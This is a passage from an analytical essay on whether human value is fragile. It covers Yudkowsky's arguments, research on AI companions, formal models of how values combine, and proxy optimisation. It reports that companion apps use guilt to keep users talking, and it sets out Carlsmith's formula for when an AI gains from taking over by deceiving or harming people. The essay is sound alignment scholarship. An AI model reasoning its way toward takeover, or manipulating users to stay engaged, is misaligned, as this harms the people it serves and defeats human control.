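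A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with such partners. When Yudkowsky said the friend would get bored, the friend answered that he would change his brain so that he didn't. This horrified Yudkowsky, because the friend was ready to give up a second value to keep enjoying the loss of the first. The friend changed his mind within a couple of years.

Yudkowsky began by claiming that romance is about as complicated as anything people do. It combines elements of being kind to friends, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies. Sympathy complicates it further, because each partner's feelings affect the other. He thought people underestimate this complexity because their brains handle so much of it without conscious effort, whereas calculus feels difficult.

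Much of the complexity of romance exists because men and women evolved partly conflicting interests and were not designed to suit each other. For example, a woman must invest at least nine months in a child, while a man may invest only a few minutes but cannot be certain that the child is his. As a result, most people are not what most of their potential partners would ideally choose.

If everyone had a tailored partner instead, they could get the pleasure of romance from something much simpler. They would lose the most complex thing they enjoy, and Yudkowsky feared that human life could easily collapse into "sterile simplicity" if it lost even one major value. He imagined men and women going off to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal partners and never dealing with each other again.

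He did not want relationships to stay as they are. He guessed that a few small changes to people's desires and behaviour could remove 90% of the needless frustration, and still leave them with partners who had wishes of their own. He also admitted that he might be prejudiced. He wanted humanity to stay together, at least for the near future, but could not argue that this wish should bind anyone who did not share it.

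The argument puts too much weight on complexity. Tax codes are complicated, but few people would mind if they were simpler. Yudkowsky himself had told people who wanted a superintelligence to maximise complexity that they really valued parental love. Conflicting interests do not seem to be what makes romance valuable either. He believed that gay and lesbian couples, who avoid the conflict between the sexes, are happier with their relationships on average, and this is no reason to think their love is worth less.

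Yudkowsky gave a better reason in reply to a comment. Someone who loves a partner who has no feelings must either deceive themselves into thinking the partner has them, or stop caring whether it does. They also miss out on a real partner's sympathy, and on any closer connection between minds that technology might allow. This reason does not depend on how complicated romance is. It resembles Nozick's example of a man who is happy only because he wrongly believes that his family and friends love him.

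### Demanding partners, loneliness and choice

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky was imagining partners who were too easy to please. A chess computer does its best to win without being sentient, and the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. An artificial partner could likewise challenge and surprise its owner, and be better for them than any human. The commenter thought that human minds are a tiny part of all possible minds, so the best partners might lie far outside that part. Giving up such partners might be worth it to keep humanity together, the commenter said, but people should not underestimate how large that sacrifice could be.

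This is a strong reply to the claim that romance would become simpler, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's better reason, because a partner can be demanding and still feel nothing. As another commenter put it, someone who plays only against computers misses out on playing with friends. Enjoying the game is different from enjoying the company, and most people presumably want both from a marriage.

Others expected most people to want sentient partners, and thought the easiest way to make a partner seem sentient might be to make it sentient. These partners would have their own lives and could join society like anyone else, so loving one would not mean loving nobody. But Yudkowsky had set such partners aside because he thought they raised different objections. One is that someone designed to love a particular customer never had a fair chance to choose anyone else.

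Artificial partners are harder to judge when the people using them would otherwise be alone. One commenter asked whether a partner without feelings is better or worse than involuntary celibacy. Another answered that celibacy might be worse but both were pretty bad, and a third replied that only a person with plenty of romantic success would think the two so similar. Someone with no prospect of a human relationship would not be giving one up for an artificial partner. Some commenters suggested using AI to give dating advice or match people with each other instead. This would preserve what Yudkowsky valued if it worked, but it might not work for everyone.

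The effect also depends on how people use these partners. One commenter compared them to pornography, which he thought was sad as a replacement for a relationship but harmless as an occasional addition to a good one. Yudkowsky's worry about men and women drifting apart applies only if many people stop having human relationships.

The most direct objection is that people should separate if they are happier that way. The commenter who made it also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency, since his small psychological changes would modify people's brains just as his friend's cure for boredom would. A defender answered that learning a language modifies the brain too, and that the kind of change is what matters. In the defender's view, couples who overcome their differences gain the satisfaction of solving a hard problem as well as happiness. This may be a reason for a couple to keep trying, but it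 doesn't justify stopping them from giving up, as Yudkowsky has already conceded. His argument can show what people would lose, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may prevent them from giving it up.

### Evidence from AI companions

Companion apps are an early, imperfect version of what Yudkowsky had in mind. In The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), a novelist describes her relationship with a chatbot on Replika, an app that claims forty million users. She set up its personality in less than five minutes. In one message, it described itself as having no desires or opinions "to balance against yours". But it was not well tailored. When she suggested that it vary its sentences, it began writing only in fragments.

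She was sure that it had no feelings, but she still felt guilty when she left a conversation without saying goodbye, and again after she told it that she hated it. The experience also made her long to talk to a man she was attracted to, so it did not replace human company for her. But she was a sceptic with many friends, and she was writing on assignment. She could see how someone with nobody else might keep talking to it.

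Some evidence suggests that AI companions help lonely people for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, people who used a companion felt less lonely over a week. The main reason seemed to be that they felt heard. This supports the objection about people who would otherwise be alone, although a single conversation with another person is a low standard to match.

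In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices. Some had to talk about personal subjects, some had to talk about impersonal ones, and others could choose. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

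But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so those who were already lonely may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how people would have felt after four weeks without one.

Today's AI companions make some demands on their users, but not the kind that makes chess against a computer interesting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In roughly four out of ten, the app replied with something likely to keep the user there, such as an appeal to guilt. In experiments, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This benefits companies that profit from their users' attention, but does little for the users.

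Experiments like these can test some of the facts that Yudkowsky's argument relies on, above all whether people with artificial partners see less of one another. Four weeks is too short to find out whether people would stop forming relationships, and ChatGPT and Replika are far from the perfect partners he imagined. A longer study could settle more of this if it measured more than loneliness. Yudkowsky expected tailored partners to make people feel good, so a fall in loneliness would not count against his argument. A rise would give it little support, because a better product might reverse the rise. To learn what people value, researchers would have to see whether people choose a partner who has feelings over one they know has none, when they would be equally happy with either.

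China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026, before long-term evidence was available. According to The Yale Review, the government is worried about falling birth rates and has banned companies from designing AI with the goal of replacing social interaction. The ban covers companies' aims and does not directly forbid adults from becoming attached to a chatbot, but if companies withdraw their products in response, users lose the choice anyway. It may also be hard to prove what a company's goal is. Replika's founders, for example, claim that their app can be a "stepping stone" to healthier human relationships. To check this claim, a regulator would need to follow users for years to see whether they ended up with more human company or less.

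## Whether losing one value loses nearly everything

A future without romance might be poorer but still well worth having. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out some other values would leave almost nothing of worth, and he supported this with three thought experiments.

### Three minds with something missing

A mind that had almost every human value but lacked boredom would find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach.

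Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but doesn't know that these feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It even feels that its experiences are wonderfully new when they are not. Yudkowsky thought this future would be good if the mind also pursued the real things, but without them it has turned itself into an experience machine.

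The last mind, by contrast, makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him. But he thought a universe with nobody to experience it might as well not exist.

Because Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one omission would be fatal, his claim could survive if one of these examples failed.

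The example without consciousness is the most convincing, since few people see any value in a world where nobody feels anything. People disagree about the other two. When Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, 55% chose the experience machine, so they presumably think a life there has some value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent in experience machines. He also considers it an open question whether a universe full of bliss would be worthless.

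Calling a future "dull" does not specify how much it is worth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to measure a future's value. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve has a value of 1. A future has a value of p if it is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise. Someone who thinks endless replay is worth less than 0.01 should therefore prefer to it a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of the best future.

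Many people who find endless replay dull might hesitate to take that gamble. But a low score can also mean that the best future is extraordinarily good. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a future could be wonderful and still score below one half.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a good future has ten equally important parts, such as happiness, freedom and friendship. Each gets a score v from 0, if it is entirely missing, to 1, if it is as good as possible. If the parts add up, the value of the future is

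V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

and losing one part costs a tenth. If they multiply, the value is

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀

and losing any part costs everything. It is also possible that a future is only as good as its worst part, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The table gives the value that remains in each case when everything else is perfect.

| How the parts combine | One part missing | One part half as good | Every part 10% worse |
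|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| They multiply | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Only the worst counts | 0% | 50% | 90% |

If the parts of value are multiplied together, leaving one out reduces the total to zero, but a 10% error in one part reduces it by only 10%. Errors of that size become serious only when there are many of them. A description of human values could therefore fail completely if it omitted friendship, yet work fairly well if it described friendship a little inaccurately.

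Yudkowsky's claim requires only some parts to multiply. Suppose that consciousness c and contact with reality r affect the value of everything else, while eight other parts add up:

V = c × r × (v₁ + … + v₈) / 8

Losing either c or r now destroys all value, but losing any one of the others, which are the majority, removes an eighth of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of the future may be roughly the product of several independent factors. A society that did well in most respects could then lose most of the possible value through one mistake, such as mistreating conscious digital beings. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave moral flaws, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, which often seemed normal at the time.

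In the toy model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them, about 0.48. The first therefore has only 7% of the value of the second. If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, it would have about two thirds.

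The model assumes that the factors are independent, which may be too pessimistic. A society that takes care over one moral question will probably take care over others. If the factors rise and fall together, more futures will do well on all of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the everyday example of someone who has good friends and enough money but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be much closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. If so, wellbeing is not simply the sum of how well each part of a life goes. But the loss is far from total, since most people think a typical life is well worth living.

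### Organic unities

The term for this kind of interaction, "organic unity," comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore's 1903 book *Principia Ethica*. Moore called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and he warned against assuming that the two are equal. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) introduces the problem with the example of a life and its days. A life consists of nothing but its days, so the simplest view is that its value is the sum of their values. Anyone who thinks a life that gets better is worth more than one with the same days in reverse order has to reject that view.

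Moore's best-known example is the appreciation of beauty. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, and that bare consciousness has little value either, but that someone's consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Let C be 1 if there is a conscious observer and 0 if not, and let O be 1 if the beautiful object exists and 0 if not. With some made-up weights, the value is

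V = 0.05C + 0.05O + 0.9CO

The two parts together are worth 1, and removing either one leaves 0.05. Two of Yudkowsky's minds fit this pattern, since one has feelings without their objects and the other has achievements without feelings. If love and discovery are organic unities, each mind loses nearly all of their value, even though each half is worth a little by itself.

*The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of Moore's book, distinguishes the parts of a good thing from the means to it. Both can be necessary for the good thing to exist. But a means is necessary only because of how the world happens to work, so its loss doesn't matter if something else has the same effect. A part belongs to the good thing itself. The test of looking for easier routes to the same effect relies on this distinction.

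Not every philosopher accepts organic unities. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle and examines his method of isolation, which is to ask what a thing would be worth if it existed alone. Someone who thinks the values of separate goods simply add up can say that the experience of beauty is a single good, and that the observer and the object are not separate goods, so the future's value would still be a sum, but of larger items.

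This reply makes little difference to how much value an omission can remove, because many values can depend on the one thing a description leaves out. Many entries on Frankena's list, such as pleasure, contentment and the experience of beauty, require consciousness. If eight out of ten equally important entries do, a future without consciousness loses eight tenths of its value, even if total value is just the sum of the separate entries.

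### Which losses would be total

Consciousness is the best candidate for a value whose loss would mean losing nearly everything, because so much else of value depends on it. Contact with reality seems to matter less, since people were fairly evenly divided over Boris.

How much value a future without novelty loses depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Suppose a new experience is worth 1 and an exact repetition is worth d. A future with N identical experiences is worth 1 + (N − 1)d, while one with N different and equally good experiences is worth N. When N is very large, the repetitive future is worth about d times as much as the varied one. A hedonist sets d at 1, so nothing is lost. Yudkowsky in effect sets it close to 0, so nearly everything is lost. People who would happily relive their best days many times, but not forever, are somewhere in between.

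Other values seem to add to a future without being necessary for the rest. A world with no music or jokes could still have friendship and science. Some values can also partly replace one another, as compassion might partly make up for a loss of sympathy.

These are judgements about imagined cases, and nobody has measured how the values on Frankena's list combine. In principle, researchers could ask people how great a risk of extinction they would accept to restore each missing value, then check whether the risk they would accept to restore two values together equals the sum of the risks for each. But people may not be able to give reliable answers about futures so unlike anything they know.

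### How much better the best future could be

A flaw can also remove most of the future's value because the best future would be so large. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, twice the resources produce twice the value if people use them equally well. They estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

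Linear views also require people to use the resources in the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far more valuable than nearly all others. They mention a survey in which over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what a distant civilisation could do. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a civilisation that chose a slightly wrong use and repeated it everywhere might lose most of the value it could have achieved.

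Someone can avoid these conclusions by holding that value has an upper limit. Suppose x happy solar systems are worth x/(x + 1), so that a single one already gets halfway to the limit. The size of the future then hardly matters. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that everything now depends on how the view treats bad things. Imagine a civilisation with a billion happy solar systems and one that is equally miserable. If good and bad things have separate limits, the total is

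1,000,000,000/1,000,000,001 − 1/2 ≈ 0.5

and one miserable system in a billion costs half the future's value. If the view subtracts the bad from the good before it applies the limit, the cost is negligible.

Separate limits, which the authors find more natural, make the best futures very hard to reach. The alternative makes them easier to reach, but it has strange results too. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery would be worth nothing, and adding one happy solar system would take it halfway to the best possible future.

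None of this directly supports Yudkowsky's claim that certain futures would contain almost nothing of worth. On a linear view, a galaxy of free and happy people can have only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible, even though every one of their lives is good.

### Whether small differences are ruinous

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, thinks "fragile" is the wrong word for what Yudkowsky's examples show. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that the examples reduce some component of human values to zero, so we can learn little from them about smaller changes. A car stops if someone removes its engine, but that doesn't mean it stops whenever the engine is slightly out of tune. Grace expects machines that learn from human examples to make the smaller kind of error, and compares these machines with programs that generate faces.

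Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. Different people would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents of how the thinking went. If a machine's values fell inside this region, the resulting future would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by another person. Someone might still lose a great deal compared with a future shaped entirely by their own values, but Grace replies that this problem would not be specific to AI.

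Grace sees a larger region around this one, made up of values whose holders behave acceptably when given suitable incentives. Even very bad people usually do nothing terrible, because doing so isn't in their interests. She accepts that incentives would probably restrain a highly capable machine less well. For her, the question is how close a machine's values must be to human ones, and nobody knows the answer.

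Grace finds it hard to describe any small error that would be a disaster. In one of her examples, a machine values satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy. Suppose a unit of resources can produce joy worth 0.51 to people or satisfaction worth 0.49, and the machine swaps these two numbers. If the values add up, it will produce satisfaction everywhere and no joy. By people's standards, the future is then worth 0.49 per unit instead of 0.51, a loss of only 4%. If the two values multiply, with 0.51 and 0.49 as their exponents, the machine will provide nearly equal amounts of both, and the loss is under 0.1%.

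A simple proof makes this general. Let U be the correct utility function and U′ the machine's, and suppose they never differ by more than ε on any outcome. If w* is the best outcome according to U and w′ is the best according to U′, then

U(w′) ≥ U′(w′) − ε ≥ U′(w*) − ε ≥ U(w*) − 2ε

The outcome the machine ranks highest is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. The machine can cause a disaster only if its utility function is badly wrong about at least one of these two outcomes.

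Yudkowsky's examples meet this condition. A utility function that omits boredom would rate a future of one endlessly repeated experience far too highly, even if it matched people's judgments about everything they have ever experienced. So a small omission from a description of human values can produce a very large error in some cases. Grace's objection is strongest against the claim that every small error does this.

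Carlsmith agrees with her that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of difference, but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim. The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for that claim concerns how widely an optimiser searches. Two utility functions may give similar scores to most familiar outcomes but differ on the far larger set that a powerful machine could reach. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong function might then score no better on the right one than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith adds that the argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the two functions diverge.

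### Fragile to what, and in which system

Turner, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, thought people who debated whether value is fragile were asking an incomplete question. He saw fragility as a measure of how much the value of the final outcome changes when something changes at the start, so it has no definite size until someone specifies the initial change and how the system then behaves.

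Changing the utility function of an agent that maximises expected utility is very different from changing the training of a machine that is still learning what people want. An agent that pursues the highest possible score may do far more damage than one that has the same flawed utility function but settles for a fairly good score. The damage also depends on the surrounding society. Turner suggested that the programs that choose what people see on social media would have taken less control of their attention in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well.

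He therefore proposed replacing the debate with three narrower questions: which errors ruin the outcome for a given kind of optimiser, which systems still produce good outcomes despite a given set of errors, and which systems people will build. People who agree about human values may still disagree about whether value is fragile because they expect different systems. Someone who expects one machine to take control quickly may call it fragile, while someone who expects many limited AI services under human supervision may deny it.

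Turner also noticed a gap in Yudkowsky's central claim. If nothing that steers the future cares about human values, nothing will optimise the future for them, but this alone does not mean that the future will contain almost nothing of worth. Turner suggested that the missing step is that a decent world needs resources, which agents with most other goals would do better to use for something else.

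Byrnes described a machine that would understand and respect people's wish to stay in control. It would ask permission before doing anything drastic or irreversible, so people could correct its other mistakes. This would protect boredom and music, along with anything the designers forgot. It would not help if the machine was wrong about what counted as control or permission, so some values may have to be right from the start.

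### Small by which measure

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought people could discuss fragility without describing the whole system, as long as they said what counts as a small change. Two outcomes that seem similar to people may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. In a world of companies run by AI, outcomes might count as close if they were equally profitable, even if people cared a lot about the difference.

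Wentworth and Turner agreed on a more exact question. If a utility function U′ differs slightly from the correct one, U, then among the outcomes the agent can bring about, are the best according to U′ still nearly the best according to U?

Wentworth proposed a toy model that looks only at the area around the best outcome. To work through a simple case, let x be the error in something that matters a great deal, such as how much freedom people have, and let y be the error in something that hardly matters, such as the colour of their houses:

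U = 100 − 100x² − y²

The best outcome has no errors and is worth 100. Suppose a machine's utility function has the same shape but a slightly different peak, and the machine brings about the outcome at its own peak. That outcome is worth 99 if the peak is at x = 0, y = 1, but nothing if it is at x = 1, y = 0, although both points are equally far from the right peak.

Limits on what the machine can do may prevent the loss. Suppose its peak is at x = 1, y = 1, but the law effectively keeps x at 0. The machine can then adjust only y, and the outcome is worth 99. Small enough errors also do little harm in either direction. At x = 0.1 the loss is 1, because an error a tenth as large does a hundredth of the harm.

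Changing the units can make the fragility disappear. If we measure freedom on a finer scale, so that X = 10x, the formula becomes U = 100 − X² − y², and a one-unit error in freedom now lowers U by the same amount as a one-unit error in house colours, even though people's values haven't changed. Whether the danger is real depends on how large an error the machine's training is likely to produce in freedom compared with house colours.

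It also matters how many directions there are. Suppose one direction matters as much as x and 999 others matter as little as y, and a total error of length 1 points in a random direction. The average loss is then

100 × 1/1,000 + 999 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1

out of 100. Some errors would still be fatal, as Yudkowsky claimed, but a typical one would be harmless. This is encouraging only if a machine's errors are close to random, and a powerful optimiser might seek out exactly the outcomes its designers got wrong.

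Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems. One is that curves of this kind describe value only near the best outcome. A future without any boredom or consciousness is far from that outcome, so the model fits the small differences Grace describes better than the omitted values Yudkowsky describes.

### What fragility adds to the case for AI takeover

Carlsmith defines fragility for any two agents, A and B, whose values would differ slightly after reflection. Value is fragile if a future that A optimised very intensely for its own values would usually be worth little by B's. The definition applies in both directions, so if a machine's ideal future would be nearly worthless by people's values, their ideal future may also be nearly worthless by the machine's.

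He separates this from the question of whether reflection brings agents closer together. Agents that start with quite different desires might all reach the same values, even if any remaining difference would be disastrous. Or small differences might survive any amount of reflection and do little harm.

Carlsmith also doubts that paperclips are a good guide to what happens when a machine's values are slightly wrong. Making paperclips is so different from what people value that even half-hearted pursuit of either goal produces little of the other. By contrast, a machine that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has a slightly odd idea of each, might behave much like a well-designed one until it searched for extreme ways to satisfy those ideas.

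Many people feel that dividing power among several agents would reduce the danger. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but has found no strong argument for it, since a future shared by several machines might contain staples and drawing pins as well as paperclips. It would help if the agents cared about one another. If A gives some weight to B's values, giving A more power also helps promote them.

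He thinks arguments for AI risk often use fragility to fill a gap left by the orthogonality thesis. A gun can shoot at many targets, but this does not show that nobody can aim it. The problem looks much harder if only a tiny target will do. However, people can also worry about AI without believing in fragility, because developers may aim too badly to hit even a large target.

Fragility matters most directly to what a machine would do with the world once it had taken over. Whether it would try to take over is a separate question, which Carlsmith analyses in terms of five factors. They can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose the machine gives a value of T to a world it controls, C to one where it cooperates and people stay in charge, and F to a failed attempt. Let p be its chance of success and I the cost it attaches to the things it would have to do along the way, such as deceiving or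 harming people. It will expect to gain from an attempt if

pT + (1 − p)F − I > C

If takeover is extremely easy, p is close to 1 and the machine can probably find a method it doesn't object to, so I is close to 0. It then gains by taking over if T is even slightly greater than C. Even if a world run by people gave it 99% of what it wants, the last 1% would be a reason to take over. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning applies even to a very virtuous machine, unless it objects to taking power as such. So when takeover is easy, the argument for expecting it hardly depends on value being fragile.

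Fragility matters much more when takeover is difficult. Let T be 1, and let F and I be 0, so that the machine gains from an attempt only if p is greater than C. If value is not fragile and people would create a world worth 0.99 to the machine, the machine needs a chance of success above 99%. If value is fragile and their world is worth only 0.01 to it, any chance above 1% is enough, so it has a strong motive to fight.

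Several things could weaken this motive. A machine with short-term goals may not care what people do with distant galaxies. If many machines had to take over together, each would get a smaller share, which lowers T. Some machines might get most of what they want from a small amount of resources, and people could promise to provide those resources. If the promise raised C from 0.01 to 0.6, the machine would need a 60% chance of success instead of 1%. The promise works only if the machine believes people will keep it.

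## What optimisation does to values left out of an objective

A machine can destroy something people value if its goal leaves that thing out and it is skilled enough to pursue the goal a long way. This can happen even if the machine never tries to take over.

### The wish machine

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. The user describes an outcome, and a time machine inside the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. The device has no mind and can't break the laws of physics.

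In the story, someone in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The device can't interpret English, so the user selects her from a photo and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

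Adding more clauses doesn't solve the problem, because people come up with each one by imagining a particular plan, seeing that it would kill the mother, and forbidding the event that causes her death. People know not to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they care whether she lives, not because they have stored a rule against it. The device has no such concern, so the user would have to judge every possible course of events in advance.

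Telling the device to keep her alive would help, but the user also wants her to be healthy, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a monster carried her off. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. Yudkowsky also asks whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

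In May 2024 he added a note that the essay is about how much information a goal has to contain, however capable the AI pursuing it, and not about what an AI can understand or predict.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the device optimises. Some readers have objected that rescues are far more common than explosions, so a weaker device would usually produce a rescue. Suppose a rescue is normally 10,000 times as likely as an explosion, but the device favours explosions because they take her further away. If it resets time after 99% of rescues and only 1% of explosions, a rescue is still about 100 times as likely. If it has the same incomplete wish but resets time after all but one in 100 million rescues, an explosion becomes about 10,000 times as likely as a rescue.

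### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving superintelligent machines an unconditional love for humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as a fixed value, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

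Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He had made the same objection three years earlier, using tiny mannequins as the example, in an email that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply.

In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had misread him. Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and Hibbard said he had never proposed using a network like that. He also expected a superintelligence to recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Finally, he pointed out that in 2004 he had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning, guided by the agreement of the people it already recognised.

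Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, made the second complaint more sharply. He wrote that Yudkowsky's machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, and that this showed a preference for "drama over reason".

Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the problem affects this kind of learning in general. He argued that a machine is its code, so it does not inspect that code and return it to the programmers if they made a mistake. While the machine is weak, it cannot make billions of tiny faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the reward they bring outweighs any number of human frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

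Yudkowsky later explained in *Magical Categories* why examples cannot settle what counts as a smile. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. A rule that counts only human smiles and a rule that also counts microscopic ones classify every ordinary photograph the same way, so the rule a machine learns depends on how it generalises. This is true, but the argument has the same weakness as the counting argument for incompressibility. Every learning system is more likely to learn some rules than others, and counting the rules doesn't show that it is more likely to learn a bad one.

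In a message of 7 June, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He gave up fixed recognition but still wanted long-term human happiness to be the machine's basic value. He then listed six conditions for a fair test of his idea:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
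- It treats death as the greatest possible unhappiness, so it has no reason to kill unhappy people.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to change their number.
- It gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness.
- It learns what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It learns how people affect one another's happiness.

A machine that met these conditions would not make microscopic smiley faces. But it might still put everyone in an experience machine, if "happiness" means a feeling. If the word also covers freedom and contact with reality, somebody has to specify those as well, and the goal is no longer simple. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into a permanent one. The dispute over recognition therefore matters less than it seems, because recognising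 one good thing perfectly does not protect the others.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this into a theorem. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about:

s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L)

The person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Both functions are continuous. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.

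The person can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, always stays within the resource limit, and eventually raises the proxy as high as that limit allows.

The first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still raise the proxy by moving a little from that attribute to a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

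This alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition under which utility can fall arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without making the world either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute can itself fall low enough. If the condition fails for some u, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise without this guaranteed loss.

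For an example of the first theorem, suppose people can divide nine units of some resource among three attributes x, y and z, and that

U = √x + √y + √z

The best split is 3, 3, 3, which is worth 5.20. Suppose the proxy is √x + √y. The robot raises it from 3.46 to 4.24 by moving to 4.5, 4.5, 0, which lowers true utility from 5.20 to 4.24.

The loss is limited because z cannot go below zero and having none of it lowers total value by only a finite amount. If the value of each attribute is its natural logarithm instead of its square root, the loss has no limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as z approaches zero. (The theorem fits exactly if each attribute is measured by its logarithm, which has no lowest level.) In the table, the robot divides whatever it takes from z equally between x and y.

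| Units left for z | Proxy, square roots | True utility, square roots | True utility, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 4.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 4.24 | 4.27 | −3.90 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | no lower limit |

The values in this example are added together, so over-optimisation can occur even when values are not multiplied together. The omitted value declines because it requires resources that the robot can use for other things.

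Over-optimisation can also look like success at first. If the world starts at 1, 1, 7, optimising the same proxy first raises true utility from 4.65 to 5.20 and then lowers it to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a simulated content recommender. The designer cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy included only two of them. Utility rose and then fell, and whichever two the proxy included, the designer eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

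The claim that optimisation sacrifices values left out of an objective depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute competes for resources. But some things people value, such as health, also help to produce others. A machine may preserve these for as long as they help it achieve its objective, just as a paperclip maximiser may trade favours when doing so leads to more paperclips.

### Protecting what nobody listed

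Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, under some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. One is to forbid the robot to change any unmentioned attribute. If the world starts at 5, 1, 3 and the robot must leave z alone, the robot moves the world to 3, 3, 3 and raises true utility from 4.97 to 5.20. Any gain in proxy utility is then also a gain in true utility. But the researchers expect it to remain difficult to make a robot leave alone a large number of things that nobody has listed. A general ban on changing the world is easier to state, but it would also rule out many useful changes.

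The other remedy is to let people replace the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from other attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy.

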